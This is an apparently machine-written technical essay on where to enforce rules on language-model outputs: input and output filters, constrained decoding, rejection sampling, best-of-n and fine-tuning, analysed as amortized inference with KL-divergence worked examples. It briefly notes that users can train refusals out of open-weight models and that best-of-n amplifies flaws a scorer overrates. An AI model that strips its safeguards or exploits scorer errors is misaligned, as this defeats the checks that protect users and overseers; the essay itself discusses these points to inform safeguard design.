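# When to train behavioral constraints into a model's weights and when to enforce them at inference time

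## The places where a constraint can be enforced

A behavioral constraint on a language model is a rule about what the model may output. Developers can enforce the rule at inference time, while the model is running, by checking, blocking or steering its answers without changing the model itself. Or they can train the model further, changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) until it follows the rule unaided. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks and safeguards, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs.

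Constraints differ a great deal. A programmer who passes a model's answers to other software needs every answer to be valid JSON, a text format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model may want the chatbot to avoid discussing investment advice, a ban that none of the model's other customers share. The model's developer wants it to refuse to help anyone build weapons.

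### A language model as a probability distribution

In mathematical terms, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, which means that every possible text has a probability and the probabilities sum to one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definition. The model builds a text from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for a special end symbol. The software draws one of these at random and adds it to the text, repeating the process until it draws the end symbol. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. If a model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.6 at the start and then gives the end symbol a probability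 of 0.5, the complete answer "Yes" has probability 0.3. A prompt changes these probabilities, so each prompt has its own distribution over answers.

A model of this kind can both generate texts and compute the probability of any given text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that many distributions don't allow both. It is easy to write a formula for exactly the outputs one wants, but there may be no quick way to sample from it, and much of the engineering of constraints comes from that difficulty.

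### Tests and scores

A constraint is a test that an output either passes or fails. If the rule is that the output must be valid JSON, an ordinary parser can check it exactly. No program can decide in every case whether a reply gives investment advice, so in practice the test is a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to sort texts into categories. Testing for dangerous help is harder still, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic designed its classifiers for the model Claude Fable 5 to block a margin of material that is very likely harmless. An error in the test carries over into every method that relies on it, at run time or in training.

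A pass-or-fail rule like this is a hard constraint. A soft constraint instead uses a score r(y) to make high-scoring outputs likelier without forbidding the others. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) puts both kinds into one formula, which multiplies the probability a(y) that the base model (the model before any enforcement) gives to an output by exp(r(y)/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. The temperature λ sets how strongly the score counts. If r is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for outputs that fail, and half of the base model's outputs pass, the share that passes rises to 73% at λ = 1 and 99.995% at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, so the hard constraint is the limiting case of the soft one.

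Even where a rule sounds absolute, there is a reason to stop short of the limit. Dai and Du observe that a learned scorer makes mistakes, and that a higher temperature limits how far they can be exploited by keeping the result closer to the base model. Hard and soft rules also combine easily. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), each requirement assigns an output a non-negative number that multiplies the model's probability, so a zero forbids the output and any other value raises or lowers its weight. The bank could combine a strict test for investment advice with a mild preference for short replies.

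### The least change that satisfies the rule

Plenty of models obey a given constraint. One that answers every question with the same valid JSON string has a perfect record and no use. What a developer wants is a model that obeys the rule and is otherwise as close as possible to the one already in hand. Kim and colleagues define that ideal as

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of a(y) b(y) over all outputs. The product sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero, and dividing by Z scales up what is left so that it sums to one. This g is the target distribution. Z has a plain meaning too: it is the acceptance rate, the share of the base model's outputs that pass the test.

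Suppose the bank's chatbot has four possible replies to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the last two give investment advice. The acceptance rate is then 0.8. Under g, the two permitted replies have probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their original ratio of five to three. Conditioning on the rule always preserves the ratios between permitted replies. In Kim and colleagues' example, if the base model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa, and both sentences pass the test, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely under g. Conditioning in this way is the only method that preserves these ratios, according to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025).

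Calling g the *least* change requires a measure of distance between distributions, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the natural logarithm of the output's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The divergence is finite when g is the first distribution and the base model is the second, but in the reverse order it is infinite if the rule forbids anything the base model might produce.

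For any distribution p that always obeys the rule, Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) + KL(g‖a)

Since no KL divergence is negative, p can never be closer to the base model than g is. A version of the bank's chatbot that always gave the first reply would lie 0.69 nats from the base model, of which 0.47 is its distance from g and 0.22 is the distance from g to the base model. Only the second part is unavoidable, and it depends only on the acceptance rate, Z: KL(g‖a) = −log Z. This distance is 0.11 nats for a rule that the base model already follows nine times in ten and 4.6 nats for one that it follows once in a hundred.

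The idea predates the current generation of models. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) treated controlled generation as finding the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model that satisfies a set of constraints. These could include both rules for each output and required averages over many outputs. The solution is unique and has the form already described: the base model's probability, times a pass-or-fail factor, times the exponential of a weighted sum of scores.

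The target distribution g, despite being the smallest change from the base model that satisfies the constraint, may still produce bad responses, because it keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the responses that pass the test. If a base model answers a dangerous request in full 999 times in 1,000 and the test rejects those answers, g contains only the remaining 1 in 1,000, which may be courteous refusals or gibberish. A developer who wants refusals has to make the test require them.

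Z is a sum over infinitely many texts, so it has to be estimated by sampling outputs from the base model and calculating the fraction that pass. By Re and colleagues' variance formula, 1,000 samples at a true acceptance rate of 1% give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rule the model seldom follows from one it nearly always follows, but far too coarse to measure violations that occur once in a million answers.

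### From the request to the weights

A developer can enforce a constraint at five points. Four lie along the path a request takes through a running system, and the fifth is the model itself.

An input filter reads the user's prompt and decides whether it should reach the model. If the filter is itself a model, it needs a separate inference pass for every request, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes. Blocking a request saves the computation needed to generate an answer, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) weighs this saving against the better information available later on. Because no output exists yet, the filter has to predict from the request whether the answer would violate the constraint, and wrong predictions can block legitimate requests. In the experiments of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an input filter cut the number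 of harmful prompts answered from 349 to 2 out of 520, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%.

The operator of a service can change such a filter without changing the main model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced these transfers by about 85% in its tests. Enforcing a constraint at inference time can therefore still involve training, but of a much smaller model. Separate filters also let a developer offer the same model under two sets of rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of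 cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted.

The provider's policy determines what a customer pays for a blocked request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains that a customer pays nothing for the input if the classifier blocks a request before any output appears, and that the fallback model then reads the input at a tenth of its normal price. The guide also distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, which come from its weights, although the customer's software receives both under the label "refusal".

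The prompt is the cheapest place to put a rule. The bank adds a sentence to the standing instructions that precede every conversation, pays for a few more tokens per request, and can rewrite the sentence within minutes without asking the model's developer. Operators can automate this step. The safeguard software around the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025) inserts behavioral instructions for models that have no separate channel for them. However, an instruction does not guarantee compliance. Kim and colleagues treat prompting as one way of approximating g, and find that it typically lets some violations through and makes the outputs less varied.

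At the decoding step, software removes every token that would break the rule, rescales the remaining probabilities, and draws the next token from those. This suits JSON, where a parser can tell at each point which characters may come next. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the distortion at each step, which is again −log Z, where Z is now the probability that the model had already given to the permitted tokens. If the model was about to write valid JSON anyway, the intervention changes almost nothing. The output always obeys the rule, but its distribution generally differs from g because the procedure considers only the next token and not the text that could follow it. The operator has to run extra computation for every token, and only somebody with access to the token probabilities can install or alter the procedure.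 Dai and Du describe how a customer who receives only finished text can still score and select among answers, but cannot reweight the tokens inside them.

An output filter tests the answer after the model has generated it. It sees both the request and the response, so it catches cases that look harmless from the request alone. The operator pays for the generation even if the answer fails, and also pays for running the filter. When an answer fails, the PLLuM software can ask the model for a repaired answer and check that too before delivering it, or it can send a fixed text instead. Another option is to sample new answers until one passes. This yields exactly g when the samples come from the base model and the test is exact, and it takes an average of 1/Z answers per request. Output filtering is weaker when answers are streamed live. Bricken and colleagues note that when a classifier interrupts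 Fable 5 partway through an answer, the text already sent stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. Any customer can add their own output filter to a model, whatever the provider does.

Training puts the rule into the weights. The developer pays for data and computation up front, and afterwards the rule adds little or nothing to the price of each answer. Changing the rule means training again, which requires either holding the weights or buying fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from the provider. Training also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning never pushes the probability of any token to exactly zero, so every output that was possible before remains possible, however unlikely.

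Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the filters on the developer's servers. The downloaded model still has its trained constraints, but these are easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can train away a model's refusals and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What training buys

Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way to amortize inference-time computation. The developer trains a model once to give directly the answers that filtering or search would otherwise have to find for each request. In their account, training reduces the work on many later inputs, whereas run-time methods repeat the work every time but can switch to a new test without retraining the model. The trained model only approximates the results of those methods, partly because a single set of weights has to serve every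 prompt (the amortization gap).

A JSON layout may change with each program that calls the model, and a parser can adapt immediately. The rule against helping with weapons applies to every request. The bank's ban falls between these two, since it may stay the same for months but applies only to one customer's traffic. In each case, training would reduce the work needed at run time but allow some errors, so the choice depends on whether the savings justify the errors.

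## Training as amortized inference, and the error it leaves

Amortized inference comes from statistics, where researchers have split the error it leaves into parts and measured each one. They used image models small enough that, with a lot of computation, they could get a nearly exact answer to compare with the amortized one.

### Encoders that replace a search

A variational autoencoder generates data, such as pictures of handwritten digits, using a network called the decoder, which turns a short list of hidden numbers z into a picture x. Training the decoder also requires working out which hidden numbers could have produced a given picture. The answer is a probability distribution over z, called the posterior, and computing it exactly would mean integrating over every possible z. Variational inference avoids the integral by searching a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians (bell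 curves), for the one closest to the posterior.

That search starts from scratch for every picture. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Cremer, Li and Duvenaud adjusted each picture's Gaussian in small steps until about a thousand steps had brought no improvement. A variational autoencoder replaces the search with a second network, the encoder, which takes the picture and outputs a Gaussian in a single pass. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes this as turning an optimization problem into a regression problem, because the encoder learns to predict the answer the search would have found.

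The encoder's answer can be wrong for two reasons. Let p be the posterior for one picture, q* the best member of the family for that picture, and q the encoder's output. Cremer and colleagues define

approximation gap = KL(q\*‖p)

amortization gap = KL(q‖p) − KL(q\*‖p)

The approximation gap would remain however long the search ran, because the true posterior may not be Gaussian. The amortization gap arises because one set of encoder weights has to serve every picture. The two add up to the inference gap, KL(q‖p), which is the difference between each picture's log-probability and the lower bound on it that training maximizes.

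Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps, in nats, on samples of the training pictures:

| Pictures | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, larger encoder | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger encoder | 3.65 | 3.09 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Amortization accounted for about half of the total error on digits and 72% of it on photographs. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap by 17% on digits and 27% on clothing. Unexpectedly, a more flexible family of distributions also reduced this gap. In a test with a deliberately weak encoder, it cut the amortization gap from 43.2 to 12.9 nats, far more than it cut the approximation gap, because its extra trainable parameters partly compensated for the weak encoder.

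Encoders make a further error on pictures that were not in the training set. On held-out clothing pictures, the approximation gap hardly changed, but the encoders did worse than on their training pictures. The larger encoder overfitted so badly that it did worse than a smaller one with a more flexible family, so a bigger network reliably reduces error only on familiar queries. To reduce the error on new pictures, Shu and colleagues added noise to the encoder's inputs during training, which forces it to give similar answers for similar pictures. The inference gap fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats on unseen digits and from 28.9 to 23.4 on a set of silhouettes, but rose slightly on a third dataset.

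Training one network to cover many models can also make it less accurate. The network in *CogFormer* (2026) estimates the parameters of whole families of models of human cognition. Its errors stayed within about 15% of those of a narrower baseline, but with the same amount of simulated training data, it captured the relationships between parameters less accurately. More training data narrowed the difference.

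### The same gaps in a language model

In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the picture, and the target distribution g for that prompt takes the place of the posterior. The slow procedure is sampling from g, for instance by drawing answers until one passes the test. The fine-tuned model, like the encoder, gives an answer directly. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied this idea explicitly by fine-tuning language models to sample from distributions that ordinary left-to-right generation cannot produce, such as the possible middles of a text whose beginning and end are fixed.

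The approximation gap is the error that would remain if a developer trained a separate copy of the model for one prompt, with unlimited data. The amortization gap is the error added by sharing one set of weights across all prompts. There is further error on prompts unlike those in training, which may be most of the prompts a public chatbot receives.

How developers collect training data affects which prompts have the most error. Dai and Du point out that if a developer draws the same number of answers for each prompt and pools the ones that pass, each prompt's share of the training data is proportional to its acceptance rate. Prompts on which the base model nearly always fails therefore contribute almost no data, even though rejection sampling takes the most compute on these prompts and amortization would save the most.

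The proportions in the table probably do not carry over to language models. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts to the encoder during training and learns to have posteriors that a Gaussian can fit, which shrinks the approximation gap. With a constraint, g cannot adapt in this way because the base model and the test fix it before training begins.

To separate the gaps in a language model, researchers would have to fine-tune a separate copy for each of many prompts and compare these copies with the shared model. There appears to be no published measurement of this kind. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) comes closest. Liu, Qian and Chen sampled eight answers to each training question from three small 2024 models, then fine-tuned each model on correct answers to questions that it had missed on its single direct attempt but solved within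 the eight samples. On new questions from two multiple-choice logic tests, one answer from the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B was as accurate as the best of two to four answers from the original model when a checker picked the correct one. Llama's accuracy on one of the tests rose from 50.3% to 62.6%.

Training thus captured part of the benefit of an eight-sample search. The experiment measures accuracy rather than nats, and it does not show whether the shortfall is due to shared weights, new questions or too little training. Training could not have captured the whole benefit, because eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include a lucky guess. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained only 0.3 percentage points, because search corrected only about 2% of its test questions and so left little to amortize.

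### From divergence to violation rate

Even without a split into gaps, the total error of a trained model says something definite about how often it breaks the rule. Write a′ for the trained model, Z′ for its acceptance rate and g′ for the distribution that results from applying rejection sampling to it. For any permitted output, g′(y) = a′(y)/Z′, so log a′(y) = log g′(y) + log Z′. All the outputs of g are permitted. Substituting this expression into the definition of KL(g‖a′) and averaging over g therefore gives an identity that Kim and colleagues prove:

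KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log Z′

The right-hand side splits the error into violations, which a rejection loop can remove, and KL(g‖g′), the distortion in the relative probabilities of permitted outputs, which it cannot. An operator who adds the loop to the trained model generates an average of 1/Z′ answers per request. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a required word, the total error was about 1.51 nats, of which 0.88 came from violations and 0.63 from distortion. All the texts started from the same empty prompt. With only one query, the amortization gap was zero by definition, so fine-tuning can evidently miss g by more than a nat for other reasons.

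Since KL(g‖g′) is never negative, −log Z′ cannot exceed KL(g‖a′), and it follows that

violation rate = 1 − Z′ ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(g‖a′))

A model within 0.01 nats of g breaks the rule at most about 1% of the time, and at 0.1 nats the limit is 9.5%. In the required-word experiment, the divergence was 1.51 nats, which gives a limit of 78%, and the actual violation rate was 58%. For small divergences the limit is almost equal to the divergence, so guaranteeing no more than one violation in a million answers would require a model within a millionth of a nat of g.

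The bound also holds for averages over prompts, because exp(−x) is convex. But a low average divergence still allows frequent violations on some prompts. For example, the mean is 0.01 nats if the divergence is zero on 99 prompts in 100 and 1 nat on the remaining one, where up to 63% of answers might break the rule.

A low violation rate does not guarantee that a model is close to g. For the bank's chatbot, g gives the two permitted replies probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. A version that gave the first reply 9,999 times in 10,000 and the second once would never break the rule, but it would be 2.79 nats from g. If it never gave the second reply, the divergence would be infinite. Kim and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they put the constraint in the prompt. The acceptance rate rose sharply, but the outputs remained far from g. A developer who measures only the violation rate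 will not detect this problem.

### Two limits on weights alone

Fine-tuning never reduces the probability of a forbidden text to zero, because the softmax function gives every possible next token a positive probability. The function converts the model's scores for these tokens into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and e to any finite power is positive.

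How much this matters depends on the token's probability and how often it could be sampled. A token that scores 20 below the leading one is about two billionths as likely. Many operators could ignore that, but a service that gives a billion answers could not if the token could appear in each of them. Training on samples from g also does little to remove rare violations. As Kim and colleagues observe, a dataset filtered to remove a banned word contains no example of what to avoid, and a model that still uses the word in one text in a thousand has added only 0.001 nats to its divergence from g.

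Deleting the banned token at each step produces true zeros, but Dai and Du's formula for step-by-step sampling shows why the result still differs from g. For a pass-or-fail rule, the probability that g gives to the next token is proportional to the base model's probability for that token, multiplied by the share of the base model's continuations from there that would pass the test. If the rule bans the word "malaria", g makes the opening of a sentence about mosquitoes spreading a risk less likely, because such sentences often end in the banned word. Deleting the word only when it comes up leaves that opening as likely as before and forces an unnatural ending. For a trained model to match g, its weights have to encode the share of passing continuations for every possible beginning.

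Kim and colleagues prove that for some constraints no efficient model can do this, even if it is allowed exact zeros. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the generally accepted conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

The proof uses logic puzzles called 3SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can be 0 or 1, for example "x1 is 1, or x2 is 0, or x3 is 1" and "x1 is 0, or x3 is 0". Setting the three variables to 1, 1 and 0 satisfies both conditions, while 0, 1 and 0 breaks the first. A proposed answer is easy to check, but if P ≠ NP, no quick method can tell for every puzzle whether an answer exists.

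Suppose the base model quickly generates a puzzle followed by an arbitrary answer, and a fast test accepts only texts in which the answer is right. Under g, a puzzle can appear only if it has a solution. If an efficient left-to-right model had the same distribution as g, anyone could quickly check whether a puzzle has a solution by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the puzzle's tokens and seeing whether the product is above zero. This contradicts the assumption.

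A theorem like this rules out a method that works for every constraint, but some constraints are still easy. If the output must begin with a certain phrase, the operator can supply the phrase and let the model continue, and the result is exactly g. Bans on single words are also solvable for n-gram models, an older kind of language model that looks only at the last few words. Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for the same bans on modern neural models and doubt that one exists, but they have no proof either way.

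The theorem also applies only to exact matches, and its proof depends on the difference between a probability of zero and a tiny one. It still allows a model that writes an unsolvable puzzle once in a million texts and is otherwise very close to g. Sampling from g can also be easy. If a tenth of the base model's texts contain a right answer, rejection sampling draws an exact sample from g in ten attempts on average. But it is hard to produce the same distribution one token at a time, with only a quick calculation at each step.

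For ordinary constraints, training is likely to leave a larger error when the start of a response reveals little about whether the whole response will comply, whatever the size of the model. A model can probably tell from the first sentence of a reply about pension funds whether the reply will give investment advice, but the first lines of a program reveal much less about whether the finished program will pass its tests.

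### Why reinforcement learning fits a different target

Fine-tuning a model on accepted samples from g minimizes KL(g‖a′), usually called the forward divergence. Much of the training that developers do is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training that maximizes only the score. If one text scores highest, the best possible model gives that text a probability of one, even if the score reflects human preferences perfectly. With a pass-or-fail score, all the permitted texts tie, so a model that always gives the same permitted reply scores as well as g.

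Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximize

average score − λ KL(a′‖a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This turns out to be a disguised form of amortized inference. Let g_λ be the soft target for this λ, a(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z_λ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ[log g_λ(y) − log a(y) + log Z_λ]. When this replaces the score in the objective, the terms in log a(y) cancel, leaving

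λ log Z_λ − λ KL(a′‖g_λ)

The constant Z_λ does not depend on the trained weights, so maximizing the objective minimizes KL(a′‖g_λ). Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, the same calculation that an encoder amortizes. The base model is the prior, the score is the evidence, and the objective is again a lower bound whose gap is a KL divergence.

Unlike in KL(g‖a′), the target is now soft, so even perfect training leaves some violations. If 1% of the base model's outputs pass and λ is 0.1, the soft target still breaks the rule in 0.45% of its outputs. The divergence also runs in the reverse direction, averaging over the trained model's outputs instead of the target's. With a hard target, KL(a′‖g) is infinite for any ordinary fine-tuned model, just as KL(a‖g) is for the base model, because the softmax gives forbidden texts some probability and g gives them none. A model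 that breaks the rule once in a billion answers would get the same infinite penalty as one that breaks it every time, so training could not lower it.

Using a finite score and a positive λ avoids the problem. As λ falls, g_λ approaches g, and each violation adds roughly 1/λ nats to the divergence. But the weight on staying close to the base model shrinks in proportion to λ, so the training objective does less to keep the answers varied.

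In the bank chatbot example, the same models score very differently under the two directions. The zeros in this table are exact, and achieving them would require deleting tokens at run time.

| Trained chatbot | Violation rate | Forward, KL(g‖a′) | Reverse, KL(a′‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the proportions of g but gives investment advice once in 100 replies | 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| Gives the first permitted reply 9,999 times in 10,000 and the second once | 0% | 2.79 | 0.47 |
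| Always gives the first permitted reply | 0% | infinite | 0.47 |

Training in the forward direction penalizes a model heavily for losing permitted answers but only lightly for an occasional violation. Training in the reverse direction does the opposite, so it is better suited to rules whose violations are dangerous, provided that the developer can accept a model with a narrower range of answers.

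Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning show this narrowing in practice. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute their loss of variety to the reverse divergence. They instead define an explicit target, g with correctness as the test, and train toward it with a family of divergences between forward and reverse, which lets a developer choose how much precision to give up for variety. On a benchmark of theorem proving in the proof-checking language Lean, their method covered more of the problems than any earlier method.

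Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence, more than the reward, explains why penalized reinforcement learning works. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades a model's text, while the distributional method of 2020 achieves results comparable to penalized reinforcement learning by minimizing a forward divergence, without maximizing reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average score rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the base model during training, and that it offers little help in choosing training settings.

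Real training runs may also stop well short of the mathematical optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the equivalence as only suggestive for this reason. It cites experiments in which an explicit penalty made little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from its starting point. At the same distance, the penalty raised the model's score but did not improve its answers by the standard the score was meant to represent.

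### Where the analogy is weak

A trained model can go wrong because it approximates its target badly or because the target itself is wrong. The theory of amortization deals only with bad approximation. An encoder's target is not in question, because the posterior follows from the decoder by the rules of probability. But the distribution g can be the wrong target, because it is defined by a test that is only a proxy for the rule the developer has in mind.

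Suppose the bank's classifier misses one in twenty replies that give investment advice and never rejects a harmless one. The base model gives advice in 20% of its replies, so 1% of all replies contain advice and still pass. A model that matched g exactly would have a violation rate of zero according to the classifier, but about 1.2% of its replies would still give investment advice.

Tests learned from human judgments are noisy. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from early work on training with human feedback, in which pairs of annotators agreed on which of two texts was better 68% to 72% of the time, and annotators agreed with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Optimization can then amplify the errors in these tests. When an operator samples from the base model and rejects answers that fail a pass-or-fail test, an answer that wrongly passes keeps its original probability relative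 to the other passing answers. With a graded score, the answers whose scores are most inflated get the largest undeserved boost.

Training also changes more than the test measures. An encoder is a separate network, so retraining it leaves a fixed decoder unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the rest of the model's abilities, and the side effects can reach well beyond the constraint. Some effects were beneficial in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The fine-tuned models correctly answered some new questions that the original model had missed in all eight samples, so training did more than reproduce the search. But the fine-tuned Llama models also got some questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. When the training data also included correct answers to questions Llama could already solve, the model made fewer new mistakes and corrected its old ones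 at a similar rate.

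## Enforcing by rejection and best-of-n

Rejection sampling doesn't change the weights, so it cannot damage a model's other abilities. It does require the model to generate extra answers, and a developer can estimate how many before building anything. The developer collects a sample of real prompts, has the base model answer each one several times, runs the test on every answer, and records the acceptance rate for each prompt.

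The rates can differ widely from task to task. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows for AI agents, each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times and passed an attempt only if it completed the task in full. One model, Sol, passed all eight attempts on 8 tasks, none on 5, and some on the other 12.

Eight attempts are too few to identify the prompts with the lowest acceptance rates. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 31% still has a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row, and it takes about 300 straight failures to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. The attempts also have to be sampled randomly, because if the software always picks the most likely token, a second attempt repeats the first.

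### What a passing answer costs

The rejection loop draws an answer, tests it, and starts again if it fails. The probability of returning a particular permitted answer y on the first draw is a(y). To return y on the kth draw, the loop must first fail k − 1 times, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1). Adding these up over all k gives

a(y) [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(y)/Z

which is g(y). The result is exact for any constraint with a correct test, and the operator needs neither the value of Z nor the model's probabilities. Since a request takes 1/Z draws on average, the number of tokens generated averages 1/Z times the length of the base model's average answer.

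However, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, no fixed number of draws is guaranteed to produce a passing answer. At an acceptance rate of 1%, half of requests finish within 69 draws, but one in twenty takes about 300 or more. Drawing answers in parallel shortens the wait but wastes computation. At an acceptance rate of 50%, a batch of eight almost always contains a passing answer, but the system generates eight answers instead of the average of two needed when drawing one at a time.

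A developer who averages the acceptance rate over prompts can badly underestimate how many draws are needed. Suppose outputs pass 99% of the time for half of a service's prompts and 1% of the time for the other half. The mean rate is 50%, so the developer would expect two draws per request. But the easy prompts need 1.01 draws on average and the hard ones need 100, so the true average is 50.5. The developer has to calculate 1/Z for each prompt and then average, because the hardest prompts account for nearly all the draws.

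With real traffic, this average may be infinite. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyzes repeated attempts at benchmark problems. For any one problem, the chance of having no success after k attempts falls exponentially. Averaged over many problems, that chance can fall much more slowly, in proportion to k^(−b), where b depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. The average number of draws is the sum of this averaged chance over all k, which is infinite if b is 1 or less. A pilot study would still produce a finite average, but it would tend to rise as the developer added prompts.

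In practice, therefore, the operator sets a limit on the number of draws. For the half-easy, half-hard traffic, the results are:

| Limit on draws | Average draws per request | Requests that get a passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 55% |
| 100 | 32 | 82% |
| None | 50.5 | 100% |

Raising the limit from 1 draw to 10 makes the service five times as expensive and yields an acceptable output for only one more request in twenty. Based on the mean acceptance rate, we would have predicted that all ten draws would fail for only one request in a thousand.

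### After a rejection

An operator can respond to a rejected answer by resampling, asking for a repair, refusing, or sending the request to another model. Only resampling produces g. It also delays every answer, even those that pass on the first try, because the software cannot show the user any text until the whole answer has passed the test.

Resampling also increases the chance that a violation gets past an imperfect test. If only 1% of the answers to a prompt comply and the test misses 5% of violations, an operator who resamples until an answer passes will deliver a violation 83% of the time. An operator who refuses after the first rejection will deliver one about 5% of the time.

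To repair a rejected answer, the software sends it back to the model with an explanation of what is wrong, as the PLLuM safeguards can do. This suits local faults, such as a missing bracket or one sentence of investment advice in an otherwise acceptable reply. A repair takes one more generation, plus the time to process the rejected answer, so it is worthwhile when the model is much more likely to fix the fault than to avoid it on a fresh attempt. However, repairs change the relative probabilities of permitted answers, because the model is responding to a different prompt.

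A refusal adds almost no delay but leaves the user without an answer. The share of requests refused is easy to predict: if the operator refuses after one failure, it is one minus the mean acceptance rate.

Passing the request to another model, as Anthropic does with flagged biology requests to Fable 5, is more useful if that model can give a permitted answer. An operator can also retry a few times first. For the mixed traffic above, allowing up to four draws before the fallback would use 2.5 draws per request on average and send 48% of requests to the other model. If the pilot study shows which kinds of prompts are hard, the operator can send those to the fallback immediately and avoid most of the wasted draws.

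### Best-of-n for graded rules

A preference for polite or concise replies has no pass mark, so a rejection loop has no point at which to stop. Best-of-n instead sets the number of answers in advance. The model generates n answers, a scorer rates them, and the software delivers the highest-scoring one. If the score is pass or fail and the software breaks ties at random, this is the same as rejection sampling with a limit of n, except that it delivers a failing answer when all n fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^n.

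To see how far best-of-n moves the output from the base model, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n u^(n−1). The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over the selected answers, which is

log n − (n − 1)/n

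This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely contain a repeat. But if a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

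The gains come mostly from the first few draws. Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the scorer's own ranking, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100. Developers can also train a model to imitate the selected answers, which avoids generating n answers for every request.

### Why quality falls at large n

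KL divergence is an average over answers, so it can be modest even when the probabilities of a few answers change a lot. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times more likely. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the scorer rate it above all others. Best-of-10 returns a flawed answer on 1% of requests, best-of-100 on 9.5%, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. A larger n also finds more of the genuinely good answers, so quality typically rises at first and then falls.

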